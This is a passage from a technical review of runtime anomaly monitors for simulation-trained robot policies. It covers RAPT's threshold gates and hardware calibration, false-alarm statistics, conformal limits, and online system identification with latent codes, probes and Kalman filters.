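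For dancing and throwing, Munn and colleagues use a reconstruction model, which checks whether the current measurement is consistent with recent ones. For walking, they use a forward-dynamics variant, which predicts the next measurement from the previous measurement and action. Averaged over all tasks, detection differs by only half a percentage point between the two, but the forward-dynamics variant did best on walking. One plausible reason is that a reconstruction model can fail to flag measurements that are consistent with each other but not with the commands sent to the motors.

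### Three gates

RAPT raises an alarm if any one of three checks, called gates, fails. The local gate compares each channel's score with that channel's own limit, which is its highest score in normal calibration data plus five standard deviations. The global gate compares the average score across all channels with a single limit, set three standard deviations above a baseline from the same data. An optional range gate checks, without using the network, whether any measurement has left the range seen in normal operation.

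The local gate detects a large change in one channel, while the global gate detects smaller changes across many channels. When the wrist score in the example rises by 12.5, the average over 96 channels rises by 12.5/96, or 0.13. If the global limit is 0.5 above the usual average, the global gate misses the change in the wrist. But a soft floor that disturbs the whole gait might raise every score by 0.6, which would push the average over the global limit while no single channel came near its own limit.

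The whole calculation takes about 1.6 of the 20 milliseconds available between actions. When an alarm sounds, the robot performs a response the operator chose beforehand, such as stopping in a fixed stance, stepping backwards after a collision, or stiffly damping its joints so that it falls in a controlled way.

### Where the thresholds come from

Munn and colleagues always train the network in simulation, but they can calibrate the limits on data from either the simulator or the robot. The monitor detects the whole reality gap if they use simulator data, but only new problems if they use robot data.

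Suppose the errors on the wrist channel are Gaussian with the predicted spread of 0.1. Over three minutes (9,000 steps) of simulated calibration data, the largest error is likely to be around 3.9 times the spread, giving a top score of about 6.2. The scores have a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the local limit is 6.2 + 5 × 0.71, or about 9.8. An error of 0.47 would reach this limit.

If the wrist on the real robot always hung 0.5 units lower than the network predicts, its score would average 11.6 and exceed the limit in about 60% of time steps. Munn and colleagues report that RAPT flagged proportional-derivative gains that were set too low at the wrist, an error that range checks alone had missed. This is a single anecdote, with no count of the configuration errors the monitor missed, but it shows that a mismatch can be visible in the scores while the robot still moves within its normal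 range.

For the hardware test, Munn and colleagues calibrated the monitor on three one-minute runs of the real robot. In the example, doing this stops the alarm by raising the limit from 9.8 to about 63. The limit rises because the constant offset increases both the highest score and the spread of the scores.

This adjustment makes the monitor less sensitive, especially to upward movement. With the new limit, the wrist has to sag a further 0.64 units before the alarm sounds, compared with 0.47 for a joint that matches the simulator. It has to move up 1.64 units to trigger the alarm, because the first 0.5 cancels the offset and brings the wrist back to where the network predicted it. A fault that moved the joint up by exactly 0.5 units would therefore lower the score. The asymmetry arises because the published rule changes the limits but not the predictions. A reconstruction model receives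 the current reading, so it may reproduce part of the offset and reduce the effect.

In the same way, the monitor will miss a fault that is present during calibration. If the wrist gains are too low during the three one-minute runs, the monitor will treat the sagging wrist as normal from then on and be less sensitive to further problems at that joint. Munn and colleagues ask for "verified" normal data, but people usually verify it by watching the robot walk, and a sagging wrist is easy to overlook. Operators could reduce this risk by first running the robot with simulation-based limits, explaining every persistent alarm, and only then recalibrating on hardware.

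### Detection in simulation

Munn and colleagues tested RAPT in simulation on walking at a commanded speed, two dances and a throwing task, running 4,096 robots in parallel for each task. Half ran normally, and each of the others had one of 15 types of fault, including sensor faults, weaker actuators, bad starting positions, changed physics and communication delays. The main measure was the true positive rate at an episode-level false alarm rate of 0.5%. The strongest competitor was LSTM-VAE, an older method that also uses a recurrent network trained to reproduce normal data.

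| Task | RAPT | LSTM-VAE | RAPT on the released data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74% | 36% | 70% |
| First dance | 67% | 44% | 70% |
| Second dance ("Gangnam Style") | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Throwing | 72% | 30% | not released |

On average, RAPT detected 72% of the faulty runs and LSTM-VAE 38%. The gap is much smaller on the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where RAPT reached 0.92 and LSTM-VAE 0.77. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty run scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. LSTM-VAE often ranks a faulty run above a normal one, but a few normal runs with very high scores raise its alarm threshold so far that most faulty runs fall below it.

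Even RAPT missed more than a quarter of the faults in a test with no reality gap, where the training and test data came from the same simulator. The measure counts every injected fault, so some of those missed may have been too mild to matter.

The last column of the table comes from the smaller data set the group released, which has one trained model per task and 128 parallel robots. Its results broadly agree with the paper's except on the second dance, where detection is 12 points lower. These are the developers' own figures, and no independent replication seems to have appeared so far. In the same data set, more simulated training data helped more on walking than on the second dance. With a quarter of the data, detection fell from 70% to 57% on walking and from 63% to 61% on the second dance.

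Munn and colleagues trained 48 models with different combinations of features to find out which parts of the design matter. Using the highest channel score instead of the average raised detection by 14.3 percentage points, the largest effect. Predicting a spread for each channel as well as a value added 10.3 points, memory of earlier time steps added 8.5, and using a moderate rather than severe bottleneck added 7.8. These are averages over a small set of combinations, so the test can't reliably show whether one feature helps only alongside another. The size of the first effect still supports the local gate, because most faults disturb a few channels and averaging over the whole body dilutes them.

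### The hardware test

The real G1 made 15 normal runs and 63 with a deliberate fault or disturbance. These included pushes, collisions, payloads, altered motor behaviour, delays, sensor noise, and observations fed to the policy in the wrong order. The normal runs lasted one, two, four or ten minutes, and the team recorded half of the longer ones the day after calibration to see whether the limits still held.

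RAPT raised an alarm in 56 of the 63 abnormal runs (89%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79–95%) and in one of the 15 normal runs (95% confidence interval about 1–30%). This supports the claim that a monitor trained in simulation can recognise most of these faults on a real robot. Fifteen normal runs are too few to show whether false alarms would be rare enough for daily use, because the result is compatible with both one false alarm in 100 runs and one in four. The intervals also assume that the runs were independent, although all of them came from one model of robot and many repeated the same kind of fault.

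The detection rate was 89% on hardware and 72% in simulation, but this does not show that detection is easier on hardware. The simulation rate was measured with the false alarm rate held at 0.5%, while the hardware limits were set from three short runs and produced a false alarm in 7% of normal runs. The mix and severity of the faults also differed.

Some faults are so severe that an alarm counts as a detection but leaves almost no time to act. The released data include 39 of the abnormal hardware runs, and several of these recordings last only 1 to 22 time steps, or less than half a second, because the fault destabilised the robot at once. The hardware logs also do not record when each fault began, so nobody can calculate response times from them. Response times can be measured in the simulated test data, where every fault starts at step 50, one second into the run. The released hardware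 runs do not include pushes, payloads, collisions or soft ground, so outsiders cannot check those results.

The first version of the paper compared the gates on hardware, in 24 abnormal and three normal runs. The learned model alone detected 16 faults. The range gate, a simple check on the range of each measurement, detected 15 alone, and the two together detected 18. With so few runs, the difference between 15 and 16 is not meaningful, so the range gate did about as well as the learned model. The learned model mainly helped with faults that stayed within the normal range, such as contact with a wall or a stumble that did not end in a fall.

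### Finding the cause afterwards

A high score on one channel shows where an abnormality appeared, but not always where it began. A fault can build up in the network's memory for many time steps before any score crosses its limit. After an alarm, RAPT therefore computes how strongly each recent measurement contributed to the final score. It uses integrated gradients, which moves gradually from a reference recording to the actual one and adds up how much the score changes with each measurement along the way. On the resulting map of channels against time, a sudden collision appears as a bright spot just before the alarm, and a slowly weakening motor appears as a long faint band.

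Munn and colleagues then gave a summary of this map, the joint movements and the task description to a large language model, which chose among 21 possible causes without training on examples. It chose correctly in 75% of cases in a difficult subset. In the first version of the paper, which used 16 recordings, adding a single camera image raised correct answers from 12 to 14, because the image could show an obstacle that looked like a motor problem in the joint sensor data. Sixteen recordings are too few for a precise estimate (12 out of 16 has a 95% interval of 51–90%), and all of them came from faults that the monitor had already detected. The developers use the diagnosis for debugging, not to trigger safety responses.

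### Monitors on other machines

Experiments on other hardware support two of RAPT's design choices, the separate limits for each channel and the calibration on the real machine.

*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) describes an experiment run on a 600 g quadcopter both in simulation and in reality. A world model, a network trained to predict future measurements from the current state and the planned actions, tracked the flight while an outside force knocked the drone off balance. In both cases the prediction error jumped at the disturbance and fell after the drone recovered. During the rest of the flight, the error was larger and fluctuated more on the real drone, because the simulation modelled it only approximately. Error limits set in simulation would therefore have left less margin against false alarms on the real drone.

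In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) moved a driving policy and its world model from a simulator to a real one-tenth-scale car. The model predicted 15 steps ahead, and the monitor raised an alarm when the average error was more than three standard deviations from its recent mean. The error surged as soon as the policy ran on the real car, and the reward, which measured speed and collisions, fell soon afterwards. The car drove jerkily, came too close to the walls and eventually crashed. This is direct evidence, though from a single transfer, that prediction error can expose the reality gap before performance collapses.

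After the system had retrained itself on the real car, Domberg and Schildbach put socks on the rear wheels to reduce friction. The reward fell by about 20% as the car slid and sometimes spun in corners, but the average prediction error barely changed. Only the turning-rate error showed a clear peak, which was hidden when it was averaged with the other channels. A local gate like the one in RAPT would have had a better chance of detecting the change. Their monitor could still use the reward as a second signal, but many robots cannot measure their reward outside the simulator.

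Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) report a larger hardware test in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*. They trained a world model entirely in simulation and used it to monitor a real robotic crane controlled by human operators. Of 240 runs, 80 were normal, 40 contained a blow to the load or its cable, and 120 had one motor slowed to between 75% and 0% of its normal speed. Each evaluation used ten normal runs of the real crane as the reference, so this method also combined training in simulation with a baseline from hardware.

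One of the world model's inputs is an estimate of the crane's current physical properties. When Beddow and colleagues compute the prediction error, they freeze this estimate at its value from the normal runs. Otherwise the estimate would change to match a weakening motor, the predictions would become accurate again, and the error would shrink. Adaptation in the monitor can therefore hide a fault, just as adaptation in the controller can.

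With accurate motion-capture measurements, the improvement over the best alternative was only 3%. A conventional physics simulation of the crane, tuned to the real machine, already reached an average precision of 0.77 with these measurements, compared with 0.17 for random scores (average precision summarises how many alarms are correct as the monitor becomes more sensitive). The advantage grew to 26% with noisy measurements from cameras alone, so learning helped most where the sensing was poor. Unlike in RAPT, Beddow and colleagues chose the alarm limits for one of their two measures using runs that included known faults. A new machine usually has only normal runs to learn from, so an operator could not expect results this good at first.

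The learned model of normal behaviour may itself be inaccurate, even if its error one step ahead is small in testing. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) compared ways of ranking learned models of the four-legged ANYmal D by their accuracy over 100 steps. In the main group of models, error one step ahead gave a poor ranking, and error eight steps ahead gave a better one. The paper also tested two checks that would have been convenient on a running robot because they needed no recording of what happened next, but neither worked as an alarm.

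### Why rare false alarms are hard to achieve

If a monitor raises a false alarm in 0.5% of ten-minute runs, an operator will see one in every 200 runs, or about once in 33 hours of walking. That sounds modest, but if the 30,000 time steps of such a run were independent, the chance p of a false alarm at each one would have to satisfy

1 − (1 − p)^30,000 = 0.005, which gives p ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁷

or one step in six million. The monitor also checks 96 channels at every step. If all of them share the allowance equally, each may exceed its limit once in about 600 million steps, and with Gaussian errors that requires a limit at six standard deviations. The wrist limit in the earlier example was at 4.7. Ninety-six independent channels with that limit would produce about seven false alarms in ten minutes.

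The real G1 did far better than this, probably because its errors are not Gaussian. One hard footfall during calibration raises both the highest score and the standard deviation, which raises the limit. Errors also persist from one step to the next. If each lasted half a second, a run would have 1,200 separate chances of a false alarm instead of 30,000, and each could have a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶. Both effects help, but three minutes of calibration data is too little to check probabilities this small. The highest score in 9,000 normal steps is not a safe limit alone. If all steps come from the same distribution, the next 30,000 will exceed it about three times on average in each channel. The five extra standard deviations have to prevent these alarms, and the choice of five is a judgement.

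Looser rules are common. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2025) sets the limit three standard deviations above the mean score for normal behaviour, for monitors of a mobile robot and a simulated ship. A Gaussian score exceeds that limit 0.13% of the time, or about 40 times in 30,000 steps. The paper's monitors judge whole forecast windows, which are far fewer than steps, but the same rule would be unusable if applied to every step of a walking robot.

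A monitor can also rank moments by danger very well and still raise too many alarms. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) monitored the internal activity of OpenVLA, a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. In simulated tasks with part of the image covered, the best monitor separated the steps just before a failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. When the warning threshold was set at the 95th percentile of scores from undisturbed runs, the monitor raised an average of 3.32 warnings per undisturbed run. Some of these may have been justified, because OpenVLA failed 43 of its 100 undisturbed runs without any monitor. But 5% of the steps in undisturbed runs exceed this threshold by construction, so some warnings are to be expected over a whole run.

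Measuring a low false alarm rate takes many normal runs, even in simulation. At a rate of 0.5%, only one or two runs in 300 raise a false alarm. RAPT reports that, for the second dance, one or two normal runs in which the robot nearly fell were setting the limit, which made the detection rate change erratically. RAPT therefore increased the number of normal runs to 837, so that the limit depends on about four of them. The near-falls count as normal because no one injected a fault, so an alarm during one counts as false, even though an operator might well have wanted the warning.

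### Conformal prediction and its assumption

Conformal prediction chooses a limit with a guaranteed false alarm rate, without assuming that the scores are Gaussian. For a robot, the calculation can use one number per run. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a simple version that takes the highest score in each successful calibration run. The guarantee then covers whole runs, so it holds even though neighbouring time steps resemble each other.

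With n calibration runs and a permitted false alarm rate α, the engineer sorts the n highest scores and sets the limit at number k from the bottom, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

If the next normal run comes from the same source as the calibration runs, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 possible ranks among theirs, so it exceeds the limit with a probability of at most α. With 50 calibration runs and α = 5%, k is 49, so the limit is the second-highest score.

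The number of runs limits the false alarm rate that the method can guarantee. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) sets its limits at the 95% quantile of 50 runs for each simulated task, but uses only 10 runs for a real task in which a mobile robot pushes a chair. With 10 runs, k would be 11, but there are only ten scores. Setting the limit at the highest score guarantees only a false alarm rate of at most one in 11, or 9%. Three runs, as in the calibration of RAPT, would guarantee only a rate of at most one in four. Guaranteeing a rate of 0.5% requires at least 199 normal runs, or about 33 hours of supervised walking if each run lasts ten minutes. Munn and colleagues decided against conformal limits because they wanted very low rates, had many channels, and saw rare spikes in normal data. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robot tasks, uses a conformal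 construction but takes the quantile without correcting for the finite number of runs, so it treats its false alarm rate as approximate.

The argument about ranks requires the scores to be exchangeable, which *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as having a joint distribution that stays the same when the scores are reordered. Someone who saw the scores without their dates could not tell which run came last. A robot that has changed since calibration breaks this condition. Its motors may run warmer, its gears may have worn, or it may walk on a different floor, and the latest run then tends to have the highest score. Changing the controller also breaks the condition. The paper notes that its guarantee can fail after an update to the safety margins, because the robots then behave differently and produce different scores.

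How much the guarantee weakens depends on how much the distribution of scores changes. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that a change in dynamics, whatever its physical cause, does not harm the guarantee if the distribution of states in which the policy fails stays nearly the same. For an alarm limit, let d be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of run scores, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The false alarm rate can then rise from α to at most α + d. If worn gears change the distribution by d = 0.2, a promised rate of 5% may rise to as much as 25%. But d is unknown on a robot in service, and estimating it requires a new set of runs.

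The guarantee also covers only false alarms. A faulty robot may still score below the limit, however many calibration runs there are. In the earlier example, a fault that moved the sagging wrist back up towards its simulated position lowered the score, and a conformal limit would miss it as the other limits do. If a changed robot's scores rise above the limit, the monitor raises an alarm whether the cause is harmless wear or a failing motor. To restore the promised false alarm rate, an engineer must first establish by some other means that the change is harmless, then collect new normal runs from the changed robot.

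## Does online system identification tell a robot that conditions have changed?

A prediction error shows that a robot's motion is unusual, but often doesn't show why. Online system identification estimates the cause directly, by inferring quantities such as payload and friction from the last few moments of motion while the robot runs. An operator would find "payload 4 kg" much more useful than a high score on one of 96 channels. But engineers built most of these estimators to help a policy adapt, and an estimate good enough for that can still work poorly as an alarm.

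### Estimating named parameters

An early design, by Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Preparing for the Unknown*, divides the controller into two networks. The first, the universal policy, takes the robot's state x together with a list of physical parameters θ, and outputs an action:

a = π(x, θ)

During training, the simulator gives the policy the true parameters and changes them often. The policy can therefore learn one behaviour for a slippery floor and another for a rough one, unlike a policy trained with domain randomization alone.

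Nobody knows the true parameter values outside the simulator, so a second network, φ, estimates them from recent states and actions. Yu and colleagues gave it only three time steps of history, the minimum needed to learn a model that involves acceleration. They trained it on simulated runs with known parameters, minimising the squared error ‖θ̂ − θ‖² between the estimated and true values.

The first version of the estimator worked badly because it was trained only on runs from a policy that had received the correct parameters. In use, a wrong estimate led to a wrong action, which produced motion unlike the training data and made the next estimate worse. Yu and colleagues therefore ran the policy on the estimator's output, recorded the resulting motion alongside the true parameters, and retrained the estimator on this data over several rounds.

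One of their tests comes close to a detection experiment. A simulated one-legged hopper crossed a track with a friction coefficient of 0.9, except between 20 and 30 metres, where they tried other values. When the coefficient there was 0.55, the estimate followed the change, although friction had never changed during a training run. A hopper whose policy received a constant 0.9 did worse, so the estimate contained information about the floor. The conditions were favourable, though, because only one parameter was unknown and training and testing used the same simulator. Yu and colleagues had not yet tried the method on a real robot.

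### Inferring a latent environment code

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, applied the idea to a physical robot but stopped estimating named parameters. They argued that exact values are hard to estimate and that the policy doesn't need them. Their method, rapid motor adaptation, was trained in two phases in simulation and then run on the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot of about 12 kg.

In the first phase, the simulator supplies 17 numbers, e, that describe the current conditions: three for the payload's mass and position, twelve for the strength of the motors, one for friction and one for the height of the terrain under the feet. An encoder network E compresses them into a latent environment code, z, of eight numbers. The base policy takes this code with the robot's state and previous action, and outputs twelve target joint angles:

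z = E(e)

a = π(x, a_prev, z)

Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together. It rewards the encoder for preserving information about the world only when that information helps the policy choose a better action.

The real robot has no access to e, so the second phase trains an adaptation module to estimate the code from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. This is possible because the difference between commanded and actual movement depends on the conditions. The true code is available in simulation, so training is again a regression that minimises ‖ẑ − z‖², on data from a simulated robot that walks using the module's imperfect estimates. On the A1, the module updates its estimate 10 times a second, and the base policy uses the latest estimate to choose 100 actions a second.

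Kumar and colleagues compared this design with several others in simulation, redrawing the conditions at random moments during each run. Rapid motor adaptation succeeded in 73.5% of runs, close to the 76.2% of a policy that received the true code. A domain-randomized policy with no estimate succeeded in 62.4%. A version that estimated the 17 named quantities succeeded in 56.5%, so in this test estimating named conditions was worse than estimating nothing. This result is awkward for monitoring because the named version is the one an operator could read.

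### What happened to the code when conditions changed

In two hardware trials, the code changed in response to a disturbance. In one, the A1 walked onto a plastic sheet covered in oil, with plastic over its feet. About two seconds into the recording, its feet began to slip and its regular gait broke down. The first and fifth numbers of the code shifted. The rhythm of the steps then roughly recovered, but the two numbers stayed at their new values and the knee torque settled slightly higher than before. The robot crossed the patch in 90% of attempts.

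In the other trial, the researchers threw a 5 kg payload onto the robot's back as it walked. The body dipped and rose again, and the second and seventh numbers of the code jumped. The step rhythm again returned roughly to normal, but with higher torque. The code stayed changed while the load remained.

Kumar and colleagues write that the module "detected" both events. The best evidence is that the code stayed changed, whereas a monitor that timed the robot's steps would have returned to normal. But a simple check on knee torque might have worked as well, since torque also stayed high.

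Detecting a change requires a rule for telling it apart from normal variation in the estimate, and the trials include no such rule. The published curves show one run of each kind, smoothed with a median filter. For each run, they plot only two of the estimate's eight numbers, a different pair each time. They do not show how much those numbers vary during an ordinary walk over rough ground. They might vary a lot, because terrain height is one of the 17 inputs, so an estimate that works properly should change on a staircase. There are no counts of false alarms or missed changes.

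An engineer could build the missing rule by recording the code over many normal runs and measuring how far each new code lies from the usual ones, using the same distance formula as for torque residuals. The limits would apply only to that trained network, because retraining can change what each of the eight numbers means. Payload might affect the second number in one version and the sixth in the next.

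The half-second history also slows the response. For 0.5 seconds after a payload lands, the module's input still includes data from the unloaded robot, and the next update may take another 0.1 seconds. The code can start to change sooner because the landing disturbs the motion, but an alarm that waits for the code to settle will take at least this long.

### Training the policy for a wrong estimate

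Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*, applied the method to Cassie, a life-sized two-legged robot. Their encoder compressed 147 numbers into a code of eight. The module estimated this code from about two seconds of history, but its error was still high at the end of training. They concluded that recent motion may not contain enough information to determine the code.

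They responded by changing the policy. In a third training phase, they froze the adaptation module and continued to train the base policy on the module's estimates instead of the true codes. They called the result A-RMA. In simulated runs of up to 20 seconds, the average time before a fall was:

| Policy | Average time to fall |
|---|---|
| Code estimated once at the start, then frozen | 7.1 s |
| Original rapid motor adaptation | 11.4 s |
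| A-RMA | 14.0 s |
| True code from the simulator | 14.2 s |

Each figure averages only ten runs, so the gap of 0.2 seconds between the last two is weak evidence of a difference. The frozen code is also a weak comparison because it is estimated at the first time step, when there is hardly any history to use. The improvement from 11.4 to 14.0 seconds is more convincing because the motion also became much smoother, with average joint jerk falling from 0.92 to 0.30.

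The third phase removes a check that was useful for detection. In the original design, good walking suggested that the estimated code was roughly right, but after retraining, the policy can walk well on a code that is consistently wrong. For example, if the module always estimated half of a load's true effect, the policy could learn to respond twice as strongly. The robot would carry the load without trouble, but anyone who interpreted the code with the original encoder would underestimate the load.

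Other later designs give the policy a signal in physical units. CARO, for instance, supplies torque residuals, but it clearly outperformed a latent code only at the heaviest load.

### Reading the memory of a policy

Some policies have no separate estimator. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, OpenAI's robotics team (2019) trained a policy with a recurrent memory, like that of RAPT's network, under very wide domain randomization. The team then looked for signs that this memory contained information about the physics, although the policy had not been explicitly trained to store it.

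The team first ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand flipped the cube 50 times. The first flip took longest, and the average then fell by about 1.6 seconds to roughly 4 seconds. When the team erased the policy's memory after the tenth flip, the next flips slowed down and then sped up again. Changing the physics but keeping the memory also slowed the flips, and the hand failed more often than after the erasure. The team attributes this to the policy continuing with actions that suited the old physics. Disabling a joint sharply raised the failure rate, which then declined over many flips. A hand that lost a joint partway through never quite caught up with one that had started without it.

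These curves show adaptation, but they average thousands of trials. On one real hand, a single slow flip could have many causes.

The second experiment came closer to producing a readable estimate. The team trained a small separate network, a probe, to predict from the memory whether a physical quantity was above or below its average, so guessing would be right half the time. For the Rubik's cube policy, the probe was right more than 80% of the time about the cube's size but only 50–60% of the time about its mass. The team suggests that size affects the difficulty of turning a face more than mass does. A related policy that tossed a block around stored more about mass, perhaps because it had to avoid using too much force, whereas the Rubik's cube policy flips the cube more deliberately. An alarm that relied on the Rubik's cube policy's memory would therefore probably miss a heavier cube.

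Another version of the probe divided the range of cube sizes into eight equal bins and gave a probability for each. When all eight bins are equally likely, the uncertainty is 3 bits. It fell by about 0.9 bits within five seconds and levelled off near 2 bits, equivalent to four equally likely bins. A probe of this kind could also estimate the uncertainty of a latent environment code. Engineers would have to check its probabilities on the real robot with known loads, because the probe learns them from simulated runs.

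Wider randomization also made the memory more informative. On the block task, the probe's accuracy in identifying size rose from 68% for the policy trained with the narrowest randomization to 83% for the one trained with the widest. Wider randomization can therefore leave more evidence of a mismatch in a policy's memory, even though it hides the mismatch in the robot's behaviour.

### Causes that recent motion cannot separate

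Suppose one joint of an arm needs 10 N·m to hold a link still. A payload raises the requirement to 12 N·m, so the controller commands 12. If there is no payload but the motor delivers only 83% of its commanded torque, the controller must command 10 / 0.83, or about 12 N·m. The joint angle, velocity and command are the same in both cases, so no estimator that uses only these measurements can distinguish the payload from the weak motor.

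Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that some parameters can vary together with identical effects. They regard the compressed code as a partial solution, because two conditions that call for the same action can share a code. This is fine for walking, but an operator responding to an alarm needs to know which condition caused it, since a payload can be removed, while a weakening motor may be a reason to stop. The training range can also lead the module to identify the wrong condition. The A1's simulated motors varied between 90% and 110% of normal strength, so a motor at 83% was outside the training data, while payloads up to 6 kg were inside it. A module trained this way would probably treat the weak motor as a payload.

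Friction is hard to estimate for a different reason. A foot sticks as long as the sideways force on it is less than the friction coefficient times the force pressing it down. If normal walking never needs a ratio above 0.2 and the contact is rigid, floors with coefficients of 0.25 and 1.0 produce the same motion. An estimator trained to minimize squared error then gives the average of all the values that fit. That average is about 2.35 for coefficients spread evenly between 0.05 and 4.5, the range used for the A1. On a wet floor with a true value of 0.25, the robot would be close to slipping while the estimate indicated excellent grip. As expected, the code in the oil trial changed after the feet had begun to slip. The hopper's friction was easier to estimate, presumably because fast hopping pushes much harder against the ground.

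Estimators also have a limited range. Suppose a network was trained only with added masses of up to 3 kg. On a robot carrying 6 kg, it may output a number near 3, attribute the rest of the effect to weak motors, or output a higher number that nothing in its training ties to the true mass. Good performance does not show that the estimate is right. Yu and colleagues trained a controller to swing up a pole on a cart, using poles of 0.2 to 0.8 m with at most 1 kg at the tip, then tested it on poles of 0.8 to 1.4 m with 1.0 to 1.9 kg. The policy performed better with the estimator's values than with the true ones. The researchers suggest that the estimator was varying its output over time to switch between behaviours the policy had already learned. The A1 also carried 12 kg after training with at most 6 kg, which is impressive adaptation but does not show whether its code could distinguish 8 kg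 from 12 kg.

Training an estimator for named parameters on a wider range than the policy is an easy way to solve part of this problem. If the policy is meant to carry up to 3 kg, for example, the estimator can train on payloads from 0 to 10 kg, as long as the simulated robot stays upright long enough to produce data. Without the wider range, an estimate that stays at the 3 kg maximum is best read as "3 kg or more".

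### A Kalman filter that reports its own uncertainty

The networks above give an estimate but no measure of its reliability. Haack, Stark and colleagues (2025) calculate both in *Adaptive Model-Based Control of Quadrupeds via Online System Identification using Kalman Filter*. The controller on their robot, a 16.2 kg Unitree Go2, plans movements from a physical model instead of using a learned policy, but the estimator could run alongside either.

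The filter estimates three parameters, θ: the robot's total mass, and that mass multiplied by the forward and by the sideways position of its centre of mass. The measurement y consists of six numbers calculated from the joint torques, which describe the total force on the feet and the total turning effect of those forces. The predicted measurement is Φθ, where the matrix Φ depends on the robot's posture and acceleration. For example, the predicted vertical force is the mass times the sum of gravitational acceleration and the robot's upward acceleration.

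Alongside the estimate θ̂, the filter keeps a covariance matrix P, whose diagonal contains the variance of each parameter. It repeats four steps 100 times a second:

P⁻ = P + Q

K = P⁻Φᵀ (Φ P⁻ Φᵀ + R)⁻¹

θ̂ ← θ̂ + K (y − Φ θ̂)

P ← (I − KΦ) P⁻

The first step raises the uncertainty by a fixed amount Q, because someone may have added a load since the last measurement. The second calculates the gain K by weighing the estimate's uncertainty against the measurement noise R. The third moves the estimate by the gain times the prediction error, and the last lowers the uncertainty to account for the new information.

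The published settings give a rough idea of how fast the estimate responds. For a robot standing still, using only the vertical force, the gain settles at a value that removes about 0.7% of the mass error at each step, so the time constant is about 1.4 seconds. Without noise, an alarm set at 2 kg above normal would sound about 0.7 seconds after a sudden 5.1 kg load.

In the same calculation, the variance of the mass estimate settles at about 0.72 kg², equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.85 kg. Haack and colleagues pass a new estimate to the controller only when this variance is below 0.695 kg². When the robot starts stepping, its accelerations add information about the mass and the variance drops below the limit. An estimate with a variance of 0.695 kg² is barely more accurate than one with a variance of 0.72 kg², so in practice the threshold separates stepping from standing. The team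 wanted this behaviour because joint friction distorts the calculated foot forces most while the robot stands, which is the real reason to trust estimates made during stepping more.

P depends on how the robot moves and on the assumed noise, but not on the measurements y, so the variance can be small while the predictions are badly wrong. On the real Go2, the mass estimate was off by about 1 kg, which Haack and colleagues attribute to biased force measurements. It also fluctuated by about 0.5 kg either way. The estimate tended to be too low, so a monitor that compared it with the weight on the data sheet could miss a 1 kg payload.

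Changes in the estimated mass were more accurate than the estimate itself. When someone added a payload, the estimate quickly rose by the correct amount. An alarm should therefore compare the current estimate with one from the same robot in a known state, much as RAPT calibrates its limits on hardware. With 5.1 kg on board, using the estimate for control reduced the average height error from 4.9 to 1.9 cm, but with no payload it increased the error from 1.3 to 1.9 cm, because the biased estimate replaced a correct nominal mass.

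A mismatch that the model has no parameter for is harder. Suppose a strap pulls the robot upwards with 50 N. The filter explains this as a loss of about 5 kg, its prediction error returns to normal, and the variance never changes. If a cable pulls the robot backwards with 50 N instead, no mass can explain the constant sideways force on the feet, so the prediction error remains. Engineers can check for this with a standard test that combines all six prediction errors into one number:

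d = (y − Φθ̂)ᵀ (Φ P⁻ Φᵀ + R)⁻¹ (y − Φθ̂)

If the model and the assumed noise are correct, d averages 6, the number of measurements. With the published noise settings, the cable would raise that average to about 8.5. A monitor would have to average d over many steps to detect the increase. Someone would first have to measure the normal average on the robot, because designers often tune the noise setting R for smooth control rather than to match the real noise. The published system uses only the variance to judge reliability. A monitor would need both d and the variance, because d can reveal a model of the wrong form and the variance shows whether the recent motion contained enough information.

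### Moving on purpose to find out

*Learning Active Task-Oriented Exploration Policies for Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Liang, Saxena and Kroemer, 2020) distinguishes passive identification, which can use whatever motion the task produces, from active identification, in which the robot moves to learn something. For a linear system with fully measured states, the paper derives the least-squares estimate of the unknown parameters. Computing this estimate requires inverting a matrix, which is possible only if the recorded states cover every direction of the state space. A robot that repeats one smooth gait may never meet a condition like this, and its data cannot reveal a fault in a movement that the policy never makes.

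A second movement can provide more information about the ambiguous joint described earlier. If the link is a uniform rod 1 m long that needs 10 N·m to stay horizontal, its mass is 2.04 kg and its inertia is 0.68 kg·m². To test the joint, the robot lets the link hang straight down, where gravity produces no torque, and accelerates it at 5 radians per second squared.

| Condition | Command to hold horizontal | Command for the probe |
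|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 N·m | 3.4 N·m |
| 0.20 kg at the tip | 12 N·m | 4.4 N·m |
| 0.68 kg at 0.3 m from the joint | 12 N·m | 3.7 N·m |
| 0.31 kg at 0.67 m from the joint | 12 N·m | 4.1 N·m |
| Motor at 83% | 12 N·m | 4.1 N·m |

The probe separates the weak motor from a load at the tip or near the joint, because inertia grows with the square of the distance and the torque from gravity only in proportion to it. The differences are only 0.3 to 0.4 N·m, so friction could easily hide them. A load two thirds of the way along the rod is still indistinguishable from a weak motor, however this joint moves, because it raises the gravity and inertia torques by the same 20%. The two can be distinguished at the next joint towards the base, because the load changes the torque that joint needs and a weak motor further out does not.

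A legged robot could probe friction in a similar way. While three feet hold the body, the fourth presses down with 30 N and pushes sideways with up to 12 N. If the foot stays in place at 12 N, the friction coefficient there is at least 0.4. If it slips before then, the coefficient is lower, and the other feet are still carrying most of the robot's weight.

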